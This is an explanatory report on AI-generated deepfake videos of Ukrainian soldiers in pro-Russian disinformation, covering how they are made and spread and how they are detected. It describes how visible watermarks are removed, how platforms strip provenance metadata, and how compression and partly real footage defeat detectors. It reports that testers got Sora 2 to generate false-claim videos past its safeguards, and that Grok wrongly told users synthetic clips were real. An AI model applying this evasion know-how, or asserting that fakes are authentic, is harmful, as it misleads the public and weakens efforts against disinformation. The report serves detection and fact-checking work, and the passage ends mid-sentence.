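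The answer counts against chance as an explanation, but chance was never the most likely alternative. Circular labelling would produce the same differences every time. So would genre conventions, since a video of a soldier will usually be about the front and a video of a mother will usually be about her children. The differences could also come from a desire for money, because people who earn their living from views quickly learn what each audience will click on. The YouTube network that DFRLab investigated, for example, attracted viewers with catchy titles and false news, such as the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv.

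The makers of at least some videos, then, probably choose a speaker and a complaint to suit a particular audience. This is a much weaker claim than that they follow a single six-step strategy, and it doesn't establish who they are. NATO's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* treats narratives as contextual evidence, to be combined with technical and behavioural evidence before anyone assigns responsibility.

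Sensity could test the larger claim with the material it already has by having separate teams assign the two kinds of label. One team would assign each video to an audience using only its language, hashtags and account. Another would code the messages without knowing which audience the first team had chosen.

Rushing, Hersch and colleagues (2026) complain that kill-chain models often lack quantitative support. Their paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, used a similar separation on 1,056 news articles. Fact-checkers had already labelled the articles true or false, and software then scored the tone of the headlines. About 46% of the false headlines were negative, compared with 15% of the true ones. The result is not circular, because the fact-checkers' verdicts did not depend on the software's scores.

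Testing for a sequence would also require the videos' posting dates. If somebody planned the sequence, grievance videos should tend to appear before surrender videos on the same channels. If the makers were following the news, surrender videos should instead cluster around the times when a town like Pokrovsk was about to fall.

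## How are the videos made, and how do they reach viewers?

Sensity AI describes three techniques used in the videos: face swaps, fully generated video and synthetic voices. Makers can combine them, and some also mix the results with real footage from the front.

### Face swaps

A face swap begins with footage of a real person. The classic method uses a neural network with two parts. An encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers that capture its expression, angle and lighting, and a decoder rebuilds a face from those numbers. The makers train one encoder on pictures of two people but give each person a separate decoder. They then run footage of the first person through the encoder and rebuild the face with the second person's decoder. This produces the second person's face with the first person's expression and lip movements, which software blends into the original frames.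 This method needs at least hundreds of pictures of each person, but many newer programs need only one photo of the new face.

Sensity AI describes Russian "actors" face-swapped onto Ukrainian soldiers. This could mean that an actor performed the complaint and the makers gave him a Ukrainian's face, so the whole scene could be a performance. It could also mean that they put a Russian's face over real footage of a Ukrainian soldier, in which case the trench, the comrades and perhaps even some of the words could be authentic. The first reading fits the company's definition of a face swap better, because under that definition the person whose face appears seems to perform someone else's actions.

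### Generated people

Sensity AI attributes the invented faces to generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Deepfakes*, published by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, explains that a GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into an image, *G*(*z*). The discriminator receives both generated images and real photographs, and outputs *D*(*x*), the estimated probability that image *x* is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the average of log *D*(*x*) for real photographs plus the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) for generated images. It adjusts the generator to decrease the same sum, which falls when the discriminator rates generated images as more likely to be real. In theory, training ends when the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image because it can no longer distinguish generated images from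 photographs.

GANs produced the first convincing portraits of people who do not exist. Videos are much harder to generate, because a soldier has to talk, turn his head and look like the same man for ten seconds.

Most current text-to-video models use another method, called diffusion. Developers add random noise to real, captioned videos and train a network to estimate the noise so that software can subtract it. To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the typed description. The network processes a clip's frames together, which helps keep a person's face and uniform the same throughout. OpenAI's Sora works this way, and its second version, Sora 2, also generates sound.

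Sensity's mention of GANs is therefore puzzling. In November 2025, *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reported that Sensity's technology had identified Sora as the source of the videos on one TikTok account. Sensity may have reused an old description in its blog post, or it may mean that some makers generated a face with a GAN and then animated it. The first seems more likely, since a text-to-video model makes the extra step unnecessary. Either way, the blog post is weak evidence that GANs produced whole clips.

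### Voices, and footage that is partly real

Speech software learns how a text should sound by training on recordings and their transcripts. The user types the soldier's complaint and picks a voice. Many programs can also copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. The makers can easily change the voice in a video, as long as they adjust the soldier's lips to match or keep them out of sight.

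Some clips need no separate voice software. The Kyiv Independent ran the video of the weeping 23-year-old through a commercial detector, which identified Sora as the likely source of both the picture and the sound.

Other videos are only partly fake. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien wrote in their April 2026 article that some of the videos in Sensity's batch combine authentic footage with generated elements, which makes inconsistencies harder to find. For example, the village in the background may be real, so looking it up won't expose the fake. Adding a Russian flag to footage of a real ruin is enough to change what the footage seems to prove, and some of the flag-raising videos that the Institute for the Study of War studied also mix real and generated material.

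### The wave of November 2025

In early November 2025, Russian troops were besieging Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine. The outcome was uncertain, but pro-Russian accounts had long since announced the city's fall. OpenAI had released its video generator Sora 2 only weeks earlier. Many people in Europe found ways to use it although it had not officially launched there, according to GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), the English version of the network's investigation, which AFP's fact-checkers carried out. "There is always an event on which one can build false information," the researcher Carole Grimaud told AFP in a story published by Prothom Alo as *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

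The first clips to attract official attention showed mass surrenders. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025), an incident record from 4 November, describes a CCD warning about such videos on TikTok. The next day, an X user posted clips of soldiers surrendering and wrote that thousands were doing so in Pokrovsk. Malashenko (2025), a fact-checker at Lead Stories, found an AI tool's watermark in the clips. Ukraine denied that its soldiers there were surrendering in large numbers.

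The video of the weeping conscript on his way to Chasiv Yar spread around Europe in the same week. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found versions with Hungarian, German and English subtitles, and then others with French, Spanish, Greek, Turkish and Japanese captions. DW found hundreds of copies. The most popular, on a Hungarian X account, had at least 1.8 million views. People who reposted the clip often added their own accusations. "Ukraine is sending its young people to slaughter," one wrote in French.

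Both newsrooms traced the clip to a now-deleted TikTok account, which DW identified as @fantomoko. The account had dozens of near-identical videos, most of them showing men in Ukrainian uniform crying in military vehicles. In one, the man weeps blood. Some of the videos still had Sora's visible watermark, but Sensity found that somebody had removed it from others.

Most of the account's clips drew few viewers, but two had more than 800,000 views each, another had more than 1.5 million and the most popular had more than 2.1 million. Together, the four had at least 5.2 million views. Another 40 clips with 3,000 views each would add only 120,000, or about 2% of the total. Nearly all of the account's views came from the four viral clips, although Sensity argues that no single clip has to go viral for the videos to work.

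### Borrowed faces

A facial recognition search led DW from the conscript's face to a young Russian streamer from St Petersburg who calls himself Kussia88 and has more than 1.3 million followers on Twitch. He did not answer DW's questions. On Telegram he responded sarcastically to speculation that he was involved, and AFP noted that he neither confirmed nor clearly denied it.

Alexei Gubanov, another streamer whose face appeared repeatedly on the account, told DW that he had "absolutely no connection" to the videos and had not consented to them. Gubanov is a critic of Putin who fled Russia and lives in New York. In one clip, a man with his face wears a uniform with a Ukrainian flag and says in Russian that he is being taken to Pokrovsk against his will. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* identifies a third streamer whose face was used, the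 Russian T2X2. It also mentions AI videos in which a man with Gubanov's face carries a Ukrainian flag on Red Square.

Nobody has established how the streamers' faces got into the clips. The Sora app let users make videos with their own likeness and keep that likeness private if they chose. If a streamer had let anyone use his, strangers could have made videos of him in uniform, but there is no evidence that this happened. The choice of faces is strange because someone who wanted an anonymous conscript would be unlikely to pick a man with over a million followers, though few viewers in Hungary or Germany would have recognised him.

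GADMO cites an AFP analysis from late November 2025, which found that propagandists increasingly used AI-generated faces or people from commercial photo libraries so that no real person would complain or sue. In one video, a supposed personal shopper for the Ukrainian president's wife describes her luxury spending. The shopper's face comes from an archive of advertising photos. In other videos, the speakers wear masks or their faces are pixelated, so there is no face to search for.

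### What the larger reviews found

Scroll.media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* reports that NBC News reviewed 21 of the soldier videos, all of which portrayed Ukrainian troops as unwilling to fight. At least half had a Sora logo, sometimes partly hidden. The soldiers speak Russian in most of them, and only eight include any Ukrainian. The Kyiv Independent, by contrast, reported that most of the videos were in Ukrainian, though the two newsrooms were probably looking at different clips. Many Ukrainian soldiers speak Russian, so the language does not show that a video is fake.

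NBC also tested how easy the videos were to make, using Sora 2 to generate videos of Ukrainian soldiers, some crying about forced service and others surrendering with raised hands and white flags behind them. NewsGuard had asked the model for videos of 20 false claims, five of them from Russian disinformation operations, and received 16. Twenty requests are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but together with NBC's experiment they show that OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent such videos. One clip in NBC's collection had a Sora watermark and showed a Ukrainian soldier being shot in the head, although OpenAI banned graphic violence.

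For the GADMO investigation, an AFP team examined more than 70 accounts that shared the videos and similar images in German, French, Polish and Slovak. The team concluded that most of the supposed phone footage from the front seemed to come from Sora 2, and that some makers used Google's Nano Banana Pro for still images. It also found the material in Greek, and in printed media in Russian and Serbian.

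Some of the makers and distributors pretended to be local. The TikTok account @muslim9090_ went by "Orc from Kharkov", using the Russian name for Kharkiv, a Ukrainian city near the front. "Orc" is a Ukrainian insult for Russian soldiers, so the name suggested that a Russian sympathiser ran the account from inside the city. AFP's disinformation reporter Anna Malpas thought this unlikely, because the authorities there hunt for saboteurs and running such a conspicuous profile would be extremely risky.

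AFP also found videos on pro-Ukrainian TikTok channels in which supposed Russian soldiers complain about poor equipment and question why they are fighting. Many of these clips show signs of AI, so the use of AI alone does not show which side made a video.

### After November

In late November 2025, the CCD published a report on the use of AI video against Ukraine's military, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. On 19 December, RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025) reported a CCD warning about a new wave of these videos. In them, invented soldiers at various points along the front describe collapsing defences, Russian troops on their flanks and commanders who do not care. The CCD later warned about videos in which invented soldiers talk about shortages and blackouts. It said AI lets propagandists produce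 such material in bulk with limited resources.

Some of the videos are jokes. Detector Media's *AI-generated videos as a tool to discredit mobilization in Ukraine* describes Sora clips in which soldiers serve draft notices to infants and check the papers of pregnant women. Hardly anyone would think the clips of infants are real, but viewers can still accept the idea behind the joke, that Ukraine will conscript anybody.

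The videos featured a wider range of characters in 2026. The three clips that Hromadske documented in early May had 915,000, 557,000 and 425,000 views, or about 1.9 million in total. The CCD also warned about AI-generated children. The fake Polish soldiers appeared in July, and NASK, a Polish state research institute, and the CCD linked them to Russia, according to the OECD. The August deepfakes of two real Ukrainian lawmakers drew far less attention. They circulated on Telegram, where a channel mostly reaches people who already follow it, so their smaller audience is not evidence that invented people draw more attention than famous ones.

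### From TikTok to the Pravda network

According to Sensity, the videos spread by a consistent route, which Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe in their April 2026 article. Somebody first uploads a video to TikTok or Telegram from a new or anonymous account. If it attracts views, likes and comments, other accounts repost it on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Pro-Russian military bloggers, or milbloggers, and the Pravda network then pick up the story. The milbloggers cover the war mostly on Telegram and have varying ties to the Russian state and army. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages.

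A new account is less of a handicap on TikTok than elsewhere, because the app shows people videos from accounts they do not follow. It tries a video on some users and shows it to more if they keep watching, so posting many versions improves the chance that one will spread. If one clip in ten becomes a hit, and each succeeds or fails independently, someone who posts 20 has an 88% chance of at least one hit. One in ten is about the rate @fantomoko achieved if it posted 40 clips. With a text-to-video model, the extra clips cost almost nothing to make. Short clips also suit the app. Alice Lee, who studies Russian influence at NewsGuard, told AFP that a fake three-minute news report would probably be too long to catch on there.

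NBC's review supports the first part of the route, except that YouTube was sometimes the starting point rather than a place for reposts. All 21 videos in the review appeared first on TikTok or YouTube Shorts. When TikTok removes an account, the copies on X and Facebook aren't affected, so they outlast the originals.

The people who repost a video can change its message. The weeping conscript talks only about his own situation. The claim that his case proves European governments are to blame came from a caption, and a different caption could have turned the video into an argument against conscription in general. Reposters therefore shape part of what German and French viewers see, and they may have had no contact with the maker. Whether anyone directs the reposting is disputed.

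The evidence suggests that the last part of the route is less orderly than Sensity describes. *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved*, by the Ukrainian civil-society group CEDEM, analyses data on the Pravda network's sources in 2025. It reports that traditional websites were rapidly losing importance as sources, while Telegram had become the main "backdoor" for Russian narratives. If the network's sites copy from Telegram channels, a video can reach them without first becoming popular on TikTok or X. Milbloggers are not always the last to receive a video either, as the Institute for the Study of War describes several of them making AI-altered footage themselves, apparently on their own initiative.

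The Pravda sites may influence chatbots more than human readers. GADMO warns that chatbots can absorb false claims that appear on enough websites in enough languages. It cites an October 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, in which almost a fifth of chatbot answers cited sources attributable to the Russian state. Someone who asks a chatbot about Pokrovsk could therefore get the story of a mass surrender without seeing the video. The study did not trace soldier videos in particular, so it is unknown how often this happens.

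Sensity has not said publicly how many of its 60 core videos completed the route. Other popular short videos also spread from TikTok to Instagram and X in much the same way as in the first two stages. Only the involvement of milbloggers and the Pravda sites sets the soldier videos apart.

### What the view counts measure

| Video | Views | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular clip on @fantomoko, November 2025 | More than 2.1 million | DW |
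| Weeping conscript, copy on a Hungarian X account | At least 1.8 million | DW |
| Second most popular clip on @fantomoko | More than 1.5 million | DW |
| Two further clips on @fantomoko | More than 800,000 each | DW |
| Most other clips on @fantomoko | A few thousand each | DW |
| Three clips from early May 2026 | 915,000, 557,000 and 425,000 | Hromadske |
| Deepfakes of two lawmakers, August 2026 | About 130,000 together in two weeks | NewsGuard |

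View counts are an unreliable measure of how many people saw a video. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view every time one of its Shorts starts or replays, however briefly anyone watches, so a clip that loops three times can produce three views from one person. Someone who sees the same clip on TikTok and again on X also counts twice, and automated accounts can inflate the numbers further. The nearly two billion views that DFRLab counted for a network of YouTube channels would come to almost 50 for every inhabitant of pre-war Ukraine. View counts also leave out some viewing, for example when people send each other a saved copy in a private chat.

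The public counters also don't show where viewers live. Account owners can usually see a breakdown by country, but outsiders can't. Even that breakdown is unreliable, because Russians use VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach TikTok and YouTube. Lee still thinks that posting on these two platforms suggests an audience outside Russia.

Language is the best available clue to where viewers are, though some languages are more useful than others. Most people who read Hungarian live in or near Hungary, so the 1.8 million views of the Hungarian copy suggest it was popular in that area. English captions give almost no indication of location. The ambiguity matters most for spoken Russian, because a Russian-speaking viewer could be a soldier in a Ukrainian trench, a pensioner in Moscow or an emigrant in Berlin.

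The search methods also bias the results. AFP's team looked for accounts in German, French, Polish and Slovak, so it found a European audience. The published counts are therefore more informative about Hungary and Germany than about the Ukrainian army, and none of them measures how many soldiers watched any given clip.

### Telegram channels that pretend to be Ukrainian

Telegram would be the obvious place to reach Ukrainians. In a national survey by the Ukrainian civic network OPORA, 73.4% of respondents named social media as their main source of news, and 78.1% of users said they got news updates through Telegram. AFP found soldier clips on numerous Russian-language Telegram channels, including "Rezident", which has "ua" in its handle and regularly claims inside information from the Ukrainian government. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, called it a pseudo-Ukrainian channel in 2022.

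The analysis firm OpenMinds examined such channels in a January 2026 report, which GADMO summarises. Many of them started long before the full-scale invasion to promote Russian narratives inside Ukraine. OpenMinds found that they now have hardly any connections to the clusters of real Ukrainian channels and are firmly within the Russian part of Telegram. It concluded that they serve less to influence Ukrainians than to give Russians a "simulated Ukrainian opposition". A Russian who follows "Rezident" can read posts that seem to come from disillusioned Ukrainians and conclude that Ukraine is about to give up.

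Telegram makes this kind of analysis possible because a forwarded message carries a record of the channel it came from. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) uses those records to map channels as points, with an arrow wherever one channel forwards another's post. Channels that mostly forward each other appear as a cluster. The records don't capture copied and pasted posts, so the researchers add a second map, which connects channels that publish similar messages. They also match the messages against a list of 380 pro-Russian narratives, which extends a database by the fact-checkers at VoxCheck.

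A lack of connections between channels does not prove that they have no Ukrainian readers. People in Kharkiv can subscribe to "Rezident" directly, and no map of forwards between channels would show them. The OpenMinds finding also concerns the channels in general, not the soldier videos that some of them share. But it does mean that a video on a channel with a Ukrainian name has not necessarily reached Ukraine, and views there may come mostly from Russians. The disinformation researcher Christopher Nehring told AFP that the AI videos also serve to present Ukraine to the Russian public as the weak side in the war and Russia as the strong one.

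The Public's *68 websites, 40 Telegram channels and 2,660 sources of propaganda* covers a study that found Russian propagandists also use pseudo-local media aimed at individual Ukrainian towns. People who want news about power cuts or shelling on their street have a practical reason to follow a local channel, whatever they think of its politics. If many Ukrainians see the soldier videos on Telegram, channels like these are a more plausible route than "Rezident".

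## How can a video be shown to be synthetic?

By the time a soldier video reaches a fact-checker, people have often cropped it, subtitled it and copied it between platforms. The fact-checker can test what the soldier says, search for his face and the original post, look for visual faults or a watermark, or run detection software. Each method fails on some videos, so careful investigators combine several.

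### The claim and the source

The weeping conscript says he is 23 and has been mobilized by the army. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, as DW pointed out, but never to 23. A check like this takes minutes and works just as well on a blurred copy, but it can't establish whether the footage is synthetic, because a real man can lie about his age on camera and a synthetic soldier can complain about a real shortage. The check also can't be used if the soldier only weeps or curses his officers, because he makes no factual claim.

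Real images can also be presented with false claims. Myth Detector examined a post about Ukrainians supposedly captured in Pokrovsk that mixed AI-made videos with real photos. The photos were from a different time, so they could not show the surrender the post described. Detection software that correctly identified the photos as real would not have revealed that the caption was false.

Facial recognition worked well on the conscript because his face belonged to a popular streamer. It works less well on an invented face, which matches nobody or at best a few lookalikes. Many real infantrymen also have few public photos and may not match anybody, so a failed search is weak evidence that the video is synthetic.

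Finding the first upload can help more, because it is usually the sharpest copy and the other videos on the account that posted it are also evidence. The account that first posted the conscript video had other clips with Sora watermarks, which makes it likely that his video is synthetic too, though an account can mix real and synthetic clips.

### Faults in the picture

In *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online*, Full Fact reports that the camouflage pattern on the conscript's sleeve changes slightly as he brings his hands to his face, and that a flat black button on his helmet develops a sharp edge. In other soldier videos, Myth Detector found glasses that merge with the skin, a name tag in no recognisable alphabet, and a crowd of prisoners in which the number of hands does not match the number of people. One soldier prays in a supermarket where all the products on the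 shelves look the same. Fact-checkers can also check whether the speaker's lips close on "p", "b" and "m", as they must in real speech, and whether all the shadows fit the same light source.

Some of these faults are much better evidence than others. DW and Myth Detector noted that the conscript's helmet does not match standard Ukrainian equipment, and Myth Detector thought it looked like one for airsoft, a game played with replica guns. But some Ukrainian soldiers wear gear they or volunteers bought, so an odd helmet is only a reason to look more closely. A button that changes shape is much harder to explain in a real video, unless the copy is so compressed that every small object wobbles.

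The larger problem is that newer generators make fewer visible mistakes. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, which produced 16,056 fakes. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. They recognised 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, one of the commercial generators.

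Expertise in AI doesn't seem to help much. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) showed 22 clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists in *Reality Perception Gap*. The students were right 55% of the time and the specialists 52%, and viewers wrongly marked about a third of the real clips as AI-made. Thirteen specialists are too few to compare the two groups, but neither group did much better than guessing. The clips in both studies had no sound, and the viewers had no account history to examine, so a fact-checker has an easier task.

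### Watermarks and signed records

Some AI companies mark their videos as AI-generated. OpenAI has said that every Sora video carries a visible watermark and a signed record of its origin, according to TechNewsWorld. The visible watermark is the easiest to defeat, because free online tools can remove it, people can crop it out, and it can disappear in a low-quality copy. Some Facebook users believed videos of soldiers were real even though the videos carried a Sora logo, Myth Detector found.

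The signed record follows a standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. The program that makes or edits a file attaches a note of what it did and a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the note is genuine and that nobody has changed the file since. Cameras can sign authentic footage in the same way. But the record is stored in the file's metadata, which many platforms delete when someone uploads a video. A screen recording also lacks the record, because it is a new file.

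SynthID, Google's watermark, avoids this problem because the mark is in the picture itself. The generator changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, but Google's software can recognise the changes even after cropping and ordinary edits. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI and other companies had adopted the system. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone with a suitable account can check a file.

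Google's detection website recognises only files from Google and its partners. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a fake image made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and the site found no SynthID mark. Novak worries that people will take such a result as proof that a picture is real. The soldier videos from November 2025 predate OpenAI's announced adoption of SynthID by about six months, so a Sora clip from that month probably has no SynthID mark either.

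A company's detector can also miss files made with that company's tools. The EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, reported that heavy compression, filters or edits can weaken SynthID, and that the detector missed a Google AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. OpenAI's checking tool did not yet accept video. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran 243 tests of the detectors that AI companies provide for their own products, and only one detector recognised all of its company's images.

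A missing mark therefore proves nothing. A SynthID mark is good evidence that somebody used AI, but not that the whole scene is fake. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the tool as identifying content that AI has "generated (or altered)", so a real trench video retouched with Google's software could also test positive. A visible logo is weaker evidence than a SynthID mark because anyone can paste a logo onto an authentic video.

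OpenAI could settle some cases itself. The company has said that it keeps internal image and audio search tools that can trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. If these work as described, they would identify a clip of a soldier as Sora's even after someone had removed the watermark and metadata. Fact-checkers cannot run these searches.

### How detection software works

Most detectors are neural networks trained on real and synthetic videos to give the synthetic ones higher scores. Some measure fine patterns that generators leave in the pixels, and others measure how the picture changes from frame to frame. A third type uses a language model that can process images to judge whether the scene makes sense.

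A low threshold for calling a video synthetic catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are authentic videos that the software marks as synthetic. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

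Ordinary chatbots are poor substitutes for detectors. In a test for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) gave three chatbots Sora videos without watermarks. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. When synthetic videos of weeping soldiers spread in November 2025, Grok told users in several languages that the clips were not AI-generated, according to Myth Detector.

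Purpose-built detectors do badly on videos unlike those they were trained on. *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports this for many current systems. Liang and colleagues measured it for seven detectors, whose AUCs had ranged from 68% to 99% on older public test sets. On the crisis videos, their average AUC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, they caught between 3% and 8% of the fakes on average, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

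How often a detector mistakes real footage for synthetic also depends on the type of footage. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set several detectors to a 5% false positive rate on their own test sets, then ran them on six public collections of authentic clips. Every detector wrongly flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one collection. The highest rates came from a collection with an unusually low frame rate. A vendor's false positive rate is therefore only a rough guide to how often the same software will wrongly flag phone footage from a trench.

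### Why reposted and partly real videos are harder

Platforms compress uploaded videos, mostly by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Many detectors look for traces of AI in that detail. A video that goes from TikTok to X and then to Facebook may be compressed three times.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of compression by simulating uploads to six platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and X. WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine pixel patterns, had an AUC of 93% before compression and close to 50% after five rounds. D3, which measures changes between frames, was weaker before compression but stayed near 69% throughout. Liang and colleagues also simulated sharing on social media, and found that language models trained to detect fakes caught 46% of them before sharing and 1.4% after.

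These losses may be avoidable. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a new detector whose average AUC stayed above 92% under strong compression. But its developers tested it themselves, partly on older generators such as Google's Veo 2, and used ordinary compression instead of passing the videos through a chain of platforms. The result would be more convincing if the detector did as well on the videos that the other detectors got wrong.

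Partly real footage can be hard for both software and fact-checkers to identify. When a few generated seconds are added to a real video, the generator can imitate the light and camera grain of the authentic part. Videos extended in this way were the hardest for both WaveRep and D3, and the students and specialists did worse than chance on them. Real footage with a person swapped in was fairly easy for some detectors.

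Detection software can also mistake real frontline footage for synthetic video. Phone cameras refocus repeatedly, produce grain in the dark and distort fast movements. When authentic videos had faults like these, D3 wrongly flagged them 39 percentage points more often than other real videos. Detectors built on language models instead missed more fakes when the scene showed war, crime or disaster, probably because authentic videos of such events are also blurry and chaotic.

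Liu and colleagues tested 18 research detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-manipulated. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes, and most caught less than 5%. An investigator who insists on so few false alarms will leave many suspicious clips unresolved. This may help explain why software confirmed with high confidence only about 10 of the 35 flag-raising videos that the Institute for the Study of War suspected in summer 2026 of being synthetic.

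### Are commercial detectors better?

Forensic analysts can probably identify synthetic videos more reliably than detection software, though the evidence is limited. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video from social media and from users of a detection platform. The AUC of open-source video detectors was 50% lower on this material than on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. This is consistent with the poor results of the students and AI specialists, since forensic analysts examine deepfakes professionally.

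*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools in September 2025 on 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and authentic videos that people had claimed were fake. Most of the material came from the United States. The published rates imply that 141 videos were fake and 32 were real, so the number of errors can be calculated.

| Tool | Fakes caught, out of 141 | Real videos wrongly flagged, out of 32 |
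|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 117 | 19 |
| Hive Moderation | 48 | 3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 89 | 2 |
| Calling every video fake | 141 | 32 |

AI or Not caught most of the fakes but also flagged more than half of the real videos. Hive flagged few real videos but missed two thirds of the fakes. Lin and colleagues write that Hive tended to flag real videos, but their own figures show the reverse. A third product, Incode, rejected videos in which it found no usable face and classified about 77% of the rest correctly. Calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, more often than any of the three commercial tools, so accuracy is a poor measure when most of the test videos are fake. ChatGPT did much better here than on the unmarked Sora clips, perhaps because it could look up well-known political fakes online.

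Two tests from 2026 used still images. NewsGuard (2026) gave five detectors 15 authentic photos of the war between the United States and Iran. The tools wrongly labelled the photos AI-generated in 10 of 75 answers (13%), and one tool was wrong about 6 of the 15 photos. Someone could cite an error like this to dismiss a real photo. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems on 100 deliberately difficult images, 21 of them real. The five commercial products had better typical results than the general-purpose AI models and open-source detectors.

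None of these benchmarks includes Sensity's software, which Deshmukh and colleagues mention among the commercial products they did not evaluate, so they give no error rate for Sensity's judgement that the 60 videos in its core dataset are AI-manipulated. The commercial video tests used fakes from 2025 or earlier, while the tests on video from 2026 generators covered research detectors and general AI models. It is therefore still unknown how often a commercial detector is wrong about a current soldier video.

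### Screening 10,000 clips

Sensity AI advises screening every file automatically, which would replace the usual expert opinion at the end of an investigation. The company says older forensic tools are slow, usually handle only one of video, images or audio, take a long time to learn and leave the interpretation to a person. Sensity sells automatic screening tools, and its post gives no error rates.

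Most of a good detector's flags can be wrong if few of the clips it screens are fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips (illustrative rates, not Sensity's). If an agency screens 10,000 clips and 10% are fake, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 fakes and 450 of the 9,000 real clips, so 67% of the flags are right. If only 2% are fake, it flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 real clips, so only 27% of the flags are right.

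If *p* is the share of clips that are fake, *t* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of real clips it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When fakes are rare, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *t*. If 2% of clips are fake, catching every fake would raise the share of correct flags only from 27% to 29%, while cutting *f* from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

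The example still supports part of Sensity's argument. With 2% fakes, analysts would have to examine 670 flagged clips instead of 10,000, and only 20 fakes would remain among the 9,330 that the software passed. That would greatly reduce their work, as long as a person examines the flagged clips before anyone calls them fake. But this result depends on the software catching 90% of the fakes. With the best result from Liu and colleagues' test, 14% caught at 1% false positives, the software would flag 28 fakes and 98 real clips, and 172 fakes would be recorded as apparently authentic.

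A second detector could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same illustrative rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, both would flag about 162 fakes and 25 real clips, so 87% of the clips flagged twice would be fake. In practice, grain or poor focus could cause both detectors to misclassify the same clip. Checking the claim or the source of a video is a better second test because errors in that check have little to do with picture quality.

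Sensity AI also says that a verdict of "fake" or "real" is not enough. It wants the software to show the reasons for a result, so that analysts can trace the reasoning and reproduce the finding. It sells this feature as well. The advice is sensible, because an analyst who learns that the software flagged a clip for grain in a dark trench can discount the result. That would help with the 490 false alarms.

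Explanations can also be wrong. Five of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested explain their results in ordinary language. At their normal settings, these detectors caught between 9% and 28% of the fakes, so for most fakes they would have given an analyst reasons to believe the fake was real. An explanation is more useful if it points to something a person can check without the software, such as the changing button on the conscript's helmet.

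## Who makes and directs the videos?

Detection software can show that a soldier in a video is synthetic, but not who made the video. Euronews (2026) wrote that "Moscow is using AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers", and Ukrinform reported that the CCD's April statement described the videos as a tool that Russia had scaled up. Such statements combine four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

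| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The video is synthetic | Visual faults, a watermark, the history of the account, or detection software |
| It favours Russia | The content, the captions and the timing |
| Russians made it | An identified maker, or login and payment records |
| The Russian state directed it | Orders, contracts, payments, or messages between officials and makers |

A video that favours Russia may not come from a Russian. A Ukrainian who opposes conscription could use Sora to make a video of a weeping soldier, and so could a teenager in any country who has noticed that such clips get views. A Russian who makes such a video may also be acting alone because he supports the war.

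The state can even direct work done by foreigners. The research team gnidaproject reports in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia, ran fake news websites for the Russian disinformation group Storm-1516. The US Treasury has reported that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, funded an AI server and a network of 100 websites, and gnidaproject is almost certain that Dougan helped build them.

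State direction is also a matter of degree. NATO's attribution framework, written jointly with Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, adapts a ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. These steps matter most for the soldier videos:

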